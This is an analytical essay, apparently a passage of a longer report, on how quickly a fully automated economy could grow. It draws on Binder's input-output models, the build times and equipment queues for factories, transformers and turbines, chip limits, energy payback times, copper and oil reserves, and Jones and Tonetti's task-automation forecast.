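If g = 0.8 and the lag is half a year, r is 0.59. This satisfies the equation because, at that rate, the economy of six months ago was 74% of its present size, and 0.8 × 0.74 is 0.59. Output then doubles in 14 months, compared with 10 months without a lag. With a two-year lag, r falls to 0.38 and output doubles in 22 months.

| Lag | Doubling time if g = 0.8 | Doubling time if g = 1.6 |
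|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 8.5 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 11 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 15 months |
| 5 years | 35 months | 26 months |

The last column shows that doubling g halves the doubling time if there is no lag, but cuts it by only about a quarter if the lag is five years. More productive equipment, cheaper machines and older production methods would therefore speed up growth much less in an economy that builds slowly.

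The average lag between committing materials and starting production is shorter than the building time, because builders commit materials gradually. Foundations sit unused for the whole project, but the last machines do so for only a few weeks. A factory that takes a year to build has an average lag of about six months, and a two-year lag corresponds to a project of about four years. Binder gave each industry its own lag, assuming that AI removes permit delays and that every project matches the fastest builds on record. With these lags, his growth rate at emergency machine use fell from 0.79 to 0.68.

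### How long plants take to build

Binder's benchmark for a fast build is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which he says was built in 168 days, or about six months. But Caixin Global (2021) specifies 168 working days, which would be nearly eight months of five-day weeks. PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) counts the 168 days from permitting to the final electrical work. Tesla received approval in July 2018 and broke ground at the start of 2019. By 30 December that year, it was assembling more than 1,000 cars a week, according to Fortune's *How Elon Musk Built a Tesla Factory in China* (2020). Going from approval to steady production took about 17 months. Tesla's battery plant in Nevada took twice as long as the Shanghai plant to start producing.

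Tesla later beat its own record with a plant for large storage batteries that took nine months from groundbreaking to operation, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025). Most factories take one to two years, and chip plants (fabs) take longer.

| Plant | Construction began | Production began | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla storage batteries, Shanghai | May 2024 | February 2025 | 9 months |
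| Tesla cars, Shanghai | January 2019 | Late 2019 | Under a year |
| TSMC chips, Kumamoto, Japan | April 2022 | December 2024 | 2 years 8 months |
| TSMC chips, Arizona | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 3.5 years |
| Hitachi Energy transformers, Mississippi | Late 2026 (planned) | 2029 (planned) | 2 to 3 years |

Construction times for power stations vary even more. Solar and wind projects usually take about a year, while plants in Asia that burn imported liquefied gas can take up to four, even without a wait for turbines, according to Argus Media. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*, in the newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), puts construction of a data centre building at roughly two years. Some companies have built much faster. Elon Musk's AI company xAI says it set up its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, but it used an empty factory and ran partly on portable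 gas turbines while it waited for more grid power.

Robot crews could work day and night, and AI could plan deliveries so that no crew stood idle. Some steps would still take a fixed time. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new fab has to run for months before most of its chips work. These steps rule out building a fab in a few weeks, but they don't explain why most factories take two years when the fastest take nine months.

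### Queues for transformers and turbines

A buyer waits for permits, for the physical work, and for earlier orders to be filled. Permit times depend on policy and differ greatly between countries. For electrical equipment, the wait for earlier orders has recently become the longest of the three.

Transformers change the voltage of electricity, and every new power station or data centre on the grid needs them. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that the typical wait in the United States has grown from about six months to more than two years over four years. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid, though POWER Magazine notes that smaller distribution transformers had become easier to get. The largest units can take up to four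 years, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). Binder estimates that manufacturing a large transformer takes about three months. On these figures, queueing accounts for about nine-tenths of a 128-week wait.

There is a similar queue for gas turbines. The three largest makers had a combined backlog of about 220 gigawatts (GW) in August 2026 (Jaffe 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). The American company GE Vernova held 116 GW of that. In the second quarter it shipped 3 GW and signed contracts for 20 GW (GE Vernova 2026). It plans to produce 20 GW a year from late 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030 (Modern Power Systems 2026). If output rises steadily between those dates, the company will clear its present backlog around the start of 2031. This fits with a report that it is now taking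 reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Buyers wait three years or more at Siemens Energy (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*) and about five at Mitsubishi Power (S&P Global 2026, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*).

The order books probably overstate real demand. GE Vernova's total includes 63 GW of reservations, which are not firm orders. Global Data Center Hub describes developers who order equipment years before they have a customer. Chevron, for example, ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their power to Microsoft. Some projects with equipment on order may never go ahead.

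Queues also delay whole projects. Oil & Gas 360 (2026) cites BloombergNEF figures showing that the lead time for an efficient new gas plant rose from three and a half years in 2023 to five in 2025. The physical work is unlikely to have become that much harder in two years, so most of the extra time is probably spent waiting for equipment.

Binder leaves queues out of his growth rates. A queue forms when orders exceed capacity, and in an economy where every industry grows at the same rate, no industry falls behind the others. That is a good reason to ignore queues once growth is steady, but a weaker one at the start, because converting today's economy would begin with existing queues and add far more orders to them.

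### Why suppliers expand slowly

GE Vernova plans to raise its turbine output by 50% in four years, or about 11% a year. Siemens Energy plans a 50% increase in its transformer capacity by 2030. Both companies have more orders than they can fill, but neither plan is close to the pace of an industrial explosion.

Gas turbine manufacturers are slow to expand partly because they fear a slump. American buyers ordered 51 GW of large gas turbines in 2025, after averaging less than 10 GW a year over two decades, according to S&P Global. Orders were last that high in the early 2000s, during a boom that soon ended. A manufacturer that builds a factory for a short boom loses money on it for years. Siemens Energy now thinks demand could stay high through 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*), and that confidence would justify faster expansion.

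Suppliers also have to wait for their own suppliers. Bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's metal case, have two-year lead times, according to Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*. Only one American mill makes the special steel that large transformers need. Hitachi Energy is spending $528 million on its Mississippi factory, which will not start production until 2029, according to Kowalski (2026), in *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*.

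Buyers can get transformers sooner by paying more. Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University, who led a November 2026 study of the problem, told Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, that utilities have to outbid data centre developers who can pay extra for speed. Companies in a hurry to build robot factories could also pay extra, but that would only move the shortage to other buyers. If demand stays high, Dvorkin and his colleague Boyu Yao expect the United States to be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years. They assume that electricity use grows by 21% by 2030. Doubling electricity use over the same period would require an increase nearly five times as large.

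AI could help most with design. Manufacturers build most large transformers to order, and the study recommends more standard designs so that one unit can replace another. AI systems could produce and check such designs quickly. They could also find spare capacity in existing factories, but they could not remove the need for new ones.

### Why the first doubling takes longest

Suppose investors put a share s of today's output into a new, fully automated part of the economy each year. This part reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate g, while the rest of the economy carries on as before. After t years, the new part's capital is (s/g)(exp(gt) − 1) times today's annual output. Let k be the economy's capital divided by its annual output. The new part has as much capital as today's whole economy after

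t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

The United States has a k of about 3 and spends about 13% of its output on physical capital. With g = 0.6, t is 4.5 years. The new part reaches 6% of the old economy's size after one year, 17% after two, 36% after three and 72% after four. It grows rapidly throughout, but it starts so small that it adds little to the total for the first two years.

The starting investment has a limited effect on t. If investors put in only 0.1% of output each year, less than a hundredth as much, t rises to 12.5 years, far less than the several centuries that a proportional increase would give. A small group of determined investors, or one medium-sized country, could therefore start the process, though it would take much longer.

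The calculation is a little pessimistic if the goal is to double output rather than capital, because the ratio of 3 includes houses and offices that an automated economy would not need. A part of the economy that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its output must earn at least 60 cents a year on each dollar of capital, which makes k about 1.7 and t about 3.6 years.

### Binder's model of the conversion

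Binder also modelled the conversion industry by industry, using US tables that cover 71 industries. In the model, a planner decides each year how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to invest, aiming to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries as soon as possible. Consumption, exports and imports stay at current levels, and no industry can produce more than its installed equipment allows.

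Machinery and metals double within months because they are a tiny part of today's economy and the planner sends them most of the new investment. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which are mainly electricity, grow slowest because they are already large and need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output. Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything else needs energy.

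If factories run around the clock with normal stops, utilities' output doubles in 2.4 years, then again in 1.4 years, and again in 1.1. If machines run only as much as they do now, the first doubling takes 4.3 years. These figures assume that new equipment starts work immediately. Binder thinks an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic, which lengthens the first doubling from 2.4 years to about 4.

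Converting existing factories would help little. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, and Binder let the planner dismantle any of it and reuse the parts. Even with an unrealistically high recovery rate, this saved only a few months. Much of the stock is housing, which is useless for making machines, and most of the rest makes things people still want. Carmakers switched to making tanks and aircraft much faster in the Second World War, partly because governments stopped them from making civilian cars.

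Robots are not the tightest limit in the model. Their number passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The early figures roughly match Epoch's estimates of what robot makers could achieve.

The model assumes that machines can do every job from the first day and that a single planner who never makes a mistake controls all investment. In reality, investors would take time to believe in the boom, as the turbine makers show, and the first automated building crews would be slow, so the transition would take longer. On the other hand, makers of chips, turbines and transformers are already expanding because of demand from AI, so the economy may have more of the right equipment by the time full automation arrives. Binder doesn't estimate the size of either effect. Since the model leaves out ordinary human delay, four to five years looks more like an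 optimistic estimate than a middle one for an economy that starts from 2026 conditions.

### How much people would have to save

Growth this fast requires a country to invest far more than it does now. With consumption fixed at today's level, investment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would keep consumption flat for that long, so he also limited the share of output the planner could invest. Each cell in the table gives the years until utilities' output doubles, then the further years until it doubles again.

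| Most that the economy can invest | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| 50% of output | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% of output | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

Investing half of output instead of as much as possible adds only about two months to the first doubling. Early on, the economy can't use more investment than that because too few factories make machines. Investment limits growth more later, once those factories exist. China has invested about 40% of its output for many years, so there is precedent for a level between the second and third rows, at least where the government wants it.

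Saving affects growth more in the long run. Economists often model saving by assuming that people prefer steadily rising consumption to consuming little now and much more later. Using such a model, Binder finds that people would consume enough to lower the growth rate at emergency machine use from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, so output would double every 2.2 years instead of every 1.2.

Rivalry between countries, however, encourages reinvestment. If two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will be more than twice as large as the second after two years. A government that feared its neighbour would therefore have a strong reason to hold consumption down.

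### Whether anybody would buy the output

During an industrial explosion, the main buyers of factories' output are other factories. Steelworks sell to machine makers, who sell to builders of more steelworks. This answers the common objection that consumer demand would limit production because nobody wants to buy a new car every other day. Somebody will pay for the expansion as long as they expect the final capacity to be worth having, just as GE Vernova's customers are paying now for power they will sell in the 2030s.

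The objection therefore depends on whether anyone will eventually want so much capacity. People will probably want the first few doublings. Output per person in the United States is roughly six times the world average, so giving everyone an American level of output would take between two and three doublings. Beyond that, demand would have to come from new products, governments competing for military power, or enormous projects that people cannot afford today. Such demand could be limitless, but that is not guaranteed.

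Lost income is a more serious problem for demand than a lack of things people want. If robots replace most workers, many people will lose the wages they would have spent. Governments or the owners of the machines could still buy the output, but poor countries would get little of it unless someone else paid. Investors who expected weak consumer demand would also build less. Weak demand is therefore a good reason to expect less investment than in the fastest scenarios, but not to expect no acceleration.

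### Whether chips would hold everything back

AI workers need chips, and advanced chips come from one of the hardest industries to expand. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and these machines depend on specialised suppliers. Readers of Binder's work have objected that chips, rather than steel or power, could be the main limit on an early industrial explosion.

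Once growth is steady, the lag formula supports Binder's reply that the economy could simply build a bigger chip industry. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, equipment that waits two years to start work reduces growth about 3.3 times as much (exp(0.59 × 2)) as equipment that starts at once. If fabs and their machines were 2% of the economy's capital, the wait would have the same effect on growth as raising their share to about 6.5%. That would lower the growth rate by roughly a twentieth.

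During the conversion, though, extra spending cannot immediately increase the supply of ASML's machines or trained engineers, and a new fab takes around three years to build. One reader suggested that chips might limit growth after the fourth doubling rather than the first.

How long it would take to convert today's economy depends mostly on how much computing it takes to replace each worker. By Binder's central estimate, a server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers, so eight million chips would replace 130 million. The world's data centres already had more computing than that by the end of 2025, though it was in use for other things. If the work takes ten times as much computing, replacing the same workers would take 80 million chips. At the top of the plausible range, it would take 800 million, and chips would be the main bottleneck for years.

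The AI systems that plan and control the work need the most advanced chips, but motor controllers, sensors and power electronics can use older designs, which fabs make without ASML's most advanced machines. More companies can make these older chips, and production would be easier to expand.

Memory chips are a recent example of a shortage. In October 2025 the South Korean maker SK Hynix said customers had already bought all the memory it would make in 2026. In December its American rival Micron announced it would close its consumer brand, Crucial, to supply larger customers such as data centres. As with transformers, supply went first to the buyers who valued it most, and others had to pay more or go without. New fabs would take years to ease the shortage.

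A shortage of this kind would limit AI labour but not stop growth. Companies would use their chips for the jobs where AI was most valuable, and people could keep doing many of the others. Chip supply will probably not prevent a first doubling, because existing computing could replace a large workforce at Binder's central estimate of the amount required. If the true requirement is ten or more times higher, waiting for new fabs could plausibly add two or three years.

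## Energy, raw materials and physical limits

Construction delays would slow the start of an industrial explosion. Shortages of energy and raw materials could slow it later, because an economy that doubled every year or two would use up its best ores and most of its oil within a few doublings. Binder's calculations suggest that scarcer metals would slow growth only slightly, but that giving up fossil fuels would slow it a lot.

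### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it must run to return the energy that went into building it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, so that it pays back its energy in ten days. If all the output goes into making more panels, the stock grows at 0.1 a day and doubles in about a week. It cannot grow faster than that even if labour, land and machines are free. In general, for a payback time of T years,

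g ≤ 1/T

and the doubling time is at least 0.69T. This limits the whole economy, because every robot and every tonne of steel needs energy. The real limit is tighter, since some of the energy has to run the factories. If only a third of it went into new panels, the doubling time would be at least three times as long.

*Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the energy payback time of solar power at about a year, depending on location, and the life of a system at about 20 years. A one-year payback implies a doubling time of at least eight months. Payback time depends heavily on sunlight. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) gives 0.44 years for a rooftop system in India and 1.42 years for the same system in Canada, which imply minimum doubling times of about four months and one year.

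Published energy payback times for solar panels may be too short for this purpose. Life-cycle studies usually credit a panel with the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, and that fuel contains two to three times as much energy as the electricity. This credit doesn't apply in an economy that no longer burns fuel and heats its furnaces with electricity.

### The cost of giving up fossil fuels

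Binder used his input-output model to compare two fully automated economies. In both, plants run around the clock except for normal stops, and nobody builds offices, drivers' cabs or anything else that only human workers need. With today's energy mix, the maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year, a doubling time of about seven months. When large solar farms and electricity replace fossil fuels, the rate falls to 0.48 and the doubling time rises to 17 months. The 1.15 figure is higher than his earlier 0.88 for the same changes, apparently because it leaves out construction delays.

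He also calculated each industry's payback time, which is how long the industry takes to make as much of its own product as its expansion uses, both directly and through its suppliers.

| Industry | Payback with today's energy (years) | Payback with solar power (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 0.08 | 1.57 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Machine tools | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 | 0.05 |

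A payback time of 1.57 years means that the solar-powered economy cannot grow faster than 0.64 a year, even though every other industry could grow many times faster. Electricity becomes the limit partly because solar farms need a lot of equipment for the power they produce, and partly because the energy to make that equipment must also come from electricity, whereas today much of the energy used to make a power station's steel and cement comes from burning fuel directly.

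If energy were free, Binder's rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, and steel and machine tools would then set the limit.

An earlier comparison in *The AI Industrial Explosion* keeps the offices and cabs and uses costs projected for 2030.

| Energy supply | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
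| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

Binder's adjusted rate of 0.59 includes construction delays and assumes that mining and drilling need twice as much equipment, but it doesn't account for a full switch from fossil fuels to solar. The extra equipment alone lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.70. Applying similar delays to the solar economy gives about 0.40, or a doubling time of 21 months. Binder similarly wrote in August that an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one.

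Even this may be optimistic, because the 2030 comparison assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel. That is reasonable for vehicles, whose engines waste most of their fuel as heat, but a cement kiln needs the heat. An economy dominated by metals and construction would probably need more electricity than he allows.

Fossil fuels give faster growth even when oil and gas are five times as hard to extract. A government racing a rival would therefore have a strong incentive to keep burning them, despite the damage to the climate.

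### Power through the night

A reader of Binder's work objected that four hours of batteries is not nearly enough to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. Four hours covers the evening but not the rest of the night, and his growth rates assume that factories run around the clock. The economy would have to buy several times as many batteries, keep another source of power, or leave its machines idle until morning. Each option would slow growth, so his growth rate of 0.45 is probably too high for an economy that runs on solar power alone.

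Philipps and Warmuth describe solar and wind as the cheapest new sources of electricity, even with enough batteries to supply power day and night. That suggests the storage is affordable, but the comparison may not hold in a fast-growing economy. Solar farms and batteries cost a lot to build and little to run, so they are cheap when interest rates are low and much less attractive when the same money could earn 50% a year elsewhere.

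### Oil

Unlike metal, which stays in use for decades, oil is gone once it burns. Binder estimates that people have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far and that about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. About a third of the oil extracted so far, or 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and equipment that exist today. Quadrupling the economy means adding three more copies of that capital, which would use up the remaining 1,500 billion barrels.

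That leaves no oil for the ships, trucks and chemical plants that would keep running in the meantime. Binder's appendix includes this use and estimates that doubling today's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. On those figures, oil would run out before the economy had doubled twice, at two and a half to three times its present size.

Growth would not have to stop there. People have used only about 16% of the world's recoverable natural gas, which could support an economy eight to ten times as large, and coal could support a far larger one. Companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas commercially, though on a small scale. The main limit on using either fuel is its effect on the climate.

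### Copper and falling ore grades

Binder worries about copper more than any other metal. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, so miners now have to process 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Halving the copper content, or grade, doubles the rock processed per tonne of metal and roughly doubles the equipment and energy needed. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Copper*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary, that lower grades affected several American mines in 2025.

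Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy's buildings and machines would require mining about the same amount again. Binder puts past production at 800 million tonnes and estimates what further growth would require.

| Size of economy | New copper needed (million tonnes) | Ore grade | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 800 | 0.37% | 1.4 times today's |
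| 5 times | 3,200 | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 7,200 | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

Flanagan puts copper reserves at 980 million tonnes, which supports the first row. The later rows are harder to meet. Binder gives 2.1 billion tonnes of identified copper, but miners had already extracted 600 million of those by 2015. The remaining 1.5 billion is less than half of what a fivefold expansion would need, and the rest would have to come from the 3.5 billion tonnes that geologists think are still undiscovered. A tenfold expansion would need more than the remaining identified copper and the undiscovered copper combined.

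However, reserves can grow as prices rise. USGS (2026) describes them as an inventory that companies develop only as far as their business requires.

A more basic obstacle is the mineralogical barrier, which the geologist Brian Skinner proposed in 1976. In ore, copper sits in separate mineral grains that a mill can float out after crushing the rock. Below a grade of about 0.1%, the copper atoms are scattered inside the crystals of ordinary rock. Extracting them requires breaking down the rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. If the economy were ten times its current size, the average new mine's ore grade would be close to this barrier and below the 0.2% that Binder considers the practical minimum for conventional mills. His multiplier of 3.3 is therefore unreliable.

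Aluminium could replace much of the copper. It conducts 61% as well for the same thickness but has a third of the density, so an equivalent cable is thicker but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium, and motors wound with it are about 1.3 times as large as copper-wound ones. Making half a kilogram of aluminium takes about 37 MJ, almost exactly what it takes today to make the kilogram of copper it replaces, so the switch would take little extra energy. Aluminium ore is also plentiful.

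### Iron and other metals

The economy that grows fastest consists largely of steel, and iron is abundant. Reserves contain 88 billion tonnes of iron, and even the poorest ores now mined are about 30% iron. Binder estimates that mining ten times as much would need at most 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne. But if mining doubled every year from today's 2.5 billion tonnes of ore, known reserves would run out in the seventh year, when the economy would be about 100 times its present size.

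Some minor metals have no easy substitute. Dysprosium helps the magnets in robot motors withstand heat, but it makes up only a small part of the rare-earth ores that contain it. Binder estimates that an economy with five to ten times today's demand for magnets would have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of rare-earth material for each tonne of dysprosium it needed. Common magnets made without rare earths store about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets.

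*The AI Industrial Explosion* tests how much these limits matter by raising the amount of equipment that mining needs. The starting growth rate is 0.79.

| Industry | Twice the equipment | Five times | Ten times | Twenty times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

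Metals have little effect because mining is only about 1% of output. The test treats scarce metals as expensive rather than unobtainable, which is reasonable for the first two or three doublings. After that, the economy would depend on substitutes and undiscovered deposits.

### A solar system built for speed

The energy figures so far describe equipment that factories already make. Binder has also asked how fast a solar power system could copy itself if engineers designed it for that purpose, but nobody has built such a system.

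Today's solar panels contain glass, metal and silicon that let them survive outdoors for decades, but Binder's panel needs to last only one year. It is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which a machine unrolls across the ground and staples down. The light-absorbing layers are perovskites, crystals that absorb sunlight so strongly that a thickness of half a micrometre is enough.

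At a sunny site, a square metre receives about 200 watts of sunlight averaged over day and night. Binder assumes the film converts 25% of it and then loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. Making the film takes about 4.1 MJ per square metre, and the film generates that much energy in 28 hours. Including cables and converters raises this to 1.7 days. Sending the power 1,000 km and storing some of it for the night raises it to 10.4 days.

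The factories need energy too, and fast growth gives them little time to repay it. In an economy growing at a rate g per day, the average machine is only 1/g days old. For the 1,000 km system with storage, Binder finds

1/g = 10.4 + 154g

where the last term is the energy in the factories, spread over their short lives so far. The solution is g = 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes about 16 days to process as much energy as went into building it.

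| Design | Energy payback (days) | Doubling time with factories (days) | Doubling time with delays too (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

If materials also spent up to 12 days in transit between steps, the doubling time would be between ten days and a month.

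The design depends on several things that do not exist yet. Factories do not make its perovskite cells at scale. Philipps and Warmuth put the best laboratory perovskite cell at 26.9% efficiency and commercial silicon modules at just under 25%, so Binder assumes that a cheap film would match the best mass-produced panels. The iron-air batteries use a catalyst that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. The design also needs enough robots to install everything without delay. The estimates of the factories' size and build time come from the AI model Claude, not an engineering firm, and put most build times at two or three weeks.

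That last assumption is far from current practice, since Binder estimates that the fastest large factory builds today take about six months. Using six months for every plant in his equation lengthens the doubling time to about five weeks, still far shorter than the 17 months for today's solar farms. The conclusion that energy supply could double in weeks or a few months therefore holds even with large errors in the details.

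Binder's calculation covers only the energy system and its factories, so it doesn't show that the whole economy could grow as fast. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to speed up because their supply chains are longer. Even with free energy, his model gives a doubling time of five or six months using existing methods.

Separating iron from oxygen takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the process, and the best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum for their metal. If every material in the 1,000 km design reached its minimum, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4.

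### What flies and rats can prove

Forethought's limit of days or weeks is based on the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats. Davidson and Hadshar excluded bacteria, some of which double in hours, as too simple to represent machines that must build an entire economy. They chose animals with brains because such animals can act on what they sense.

These examples show that physical law allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly. They are weak evidence about industry, because flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made. If rats had to grow their own grain, the grain supply would limit their population. Animals also build themselves from carbon, water and a few minerals at body temperature, while factories need steel, copper and silicon, which take intense heat to refine. Algae collect their own energy and double in a few hours in good conditions, but they cannot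 generate electricity to run a steelworks.

A reader of the forum version of Forethought's note objected to calling the animal figures an upper limit on speed, since engineers might do better than evolution. The objection is correct, because an example of fast copying cannot show that nothing faster is possible. But the figures do not guarantee that industry can match those speeds either. Binder's energy calculation is more informative because it counts the materials that a real power system would need.

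### Smaller machines and nanotechnology

Small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones because a cutting tool moving at the same speed crosses a part one-fifth as long in one-fifth of the time. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a machine shop at one-fifth scale, running all day with cheaper equipment, could double in about five weeks. It would multiply at that size before building full-sized goods. The estimate is crude, and the reader noted that ovens and electric motors do not speed up in this way.

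Even an economy built on nanotechnology would need energy. According to Binder, molecular machines would face the same minimum energy requirements for storing power overnight and sending it long distances, which would keep the doubling time at weeks. If the machines used power where and when they generated it, the energy limit would depend only on the thickness of the solar film, and he cannot rule out doubling times of several days. No design for such an economy exists, so these doubling times reflect only what energy requirements permit.

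### How long the fastest growth could last

Land limits how far solar power can grow. Binder calculates that covering all land with his panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, about 330 times the roughly 18 the world uses now. Reaching that ceiling would take a little over eight doublings, though leaving room for farms and forests would lower the ceiling. The economy would get there in about eight years if it doubled every year, or four months if it doubled every two weeks. Materials would run short sooner, since panels of this design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts unless engineers found substitutes.

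This weakens Forethought's case for growth that speeds up until doublings take days. Its calculation allows robot numbers to grow a billionfold because it starts from fewer than 100,000 humanoids, but the rest of the economy's machines start much closer to the energy ceiling. If three doublings of output halve costs, as Forethought's figure for the whole economy suggests, eight doublings would make growth only about seven times faster. A one-year doubling time would shrink only to about seven weeks before the economy reached the energy ceiling, unless it learned to produce far more from each unit of energy or expanded into space.

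## Tasks that stay human, regulation and slow adoption

Binder's growth rates assume that machines can do every job in production and that owners can build as fast as the machines allow. Economists who expect slow growth usually doubt one or both assumptions. Some tasks may stay human for decades, the law may reserve others for people, and companies and officials may be slow to change how they work. These obstacles are a stronger argument against an industrial explosion than shortages of copper or energy, because physical limits might stretch the doubling time to about two years, while a few slow tasks could keep growth close to its present rate.

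### How a few slow tasks limit output

The effect of a slow task depends on how easily other tasks can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, just as a car needs four wheels however many engines the factory has. When σ is between zero and one, doing more of one task can make up for a shortage of another, but only up to a limit.

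Suppose people keep doing tasks worth a share s of total output, and machines multiply the output of every other task by m. Total output then rises by a factor of

(s + (1 − s) × m^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1. If people keep 5% of tasks by value and machines do ten times as much of the rest, output rises by a factor of 1/(0.05 + 0.95/10), or 6.9. If machines do unlimited amounts of the rest, the second term disappears and output rises by a factor of 1/0.05, or 20. The table shows the same calculation for other elasticities.

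| Elasticity of substitution | Other tasks produce 10 times as much | Other tasks produce unlimited amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.3 | 3.5 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 8.5 times | 8,000 times |

The limit is therefore very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured well. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 and cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour. Estimates of this kind come from how firms responded to ordinary price changes. If one task became hundreds of times scarcer than the others, engineers would have a strong reason to redesign products to need less of it, as Cadillac's engineers did when they cut the number of bumper fasteners from 217 to 34. The elasticity over a decade or more is probably higher than these estimates,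 but there is no good evidence on how much higher.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

The two Stanford economists divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do. In their model, machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people. To measure past automation, the economists asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and judge which ones machines did in each decade. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over roughly 2% of the tasks that people were still doing.

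Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, by their estimate at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, because the tasks left to people would have held back everything else.

To project future growth, they add a feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If automation continues as it has in the past, the growth rate rises very slowly. In their January 2026 draft, output per person is 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. In the March version, the 2060 figure is 13%, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. The corresponding gain is 15% in Jones (2026), *A.I. and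 Our Economic Future*, the slides from a talk in May.

They also simulate an economy in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. In the March version, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In reality, energy would run short before income became infinite. The simulation starts in about 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, roughly twice the long-run American rate, so it has already outpaced the real economy.

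In the disclaimer to their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results, and they still warn in the March version that the numbers may change. In their robustness checks, if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The data would then be consistent with machines having improved hardly any faster than people.

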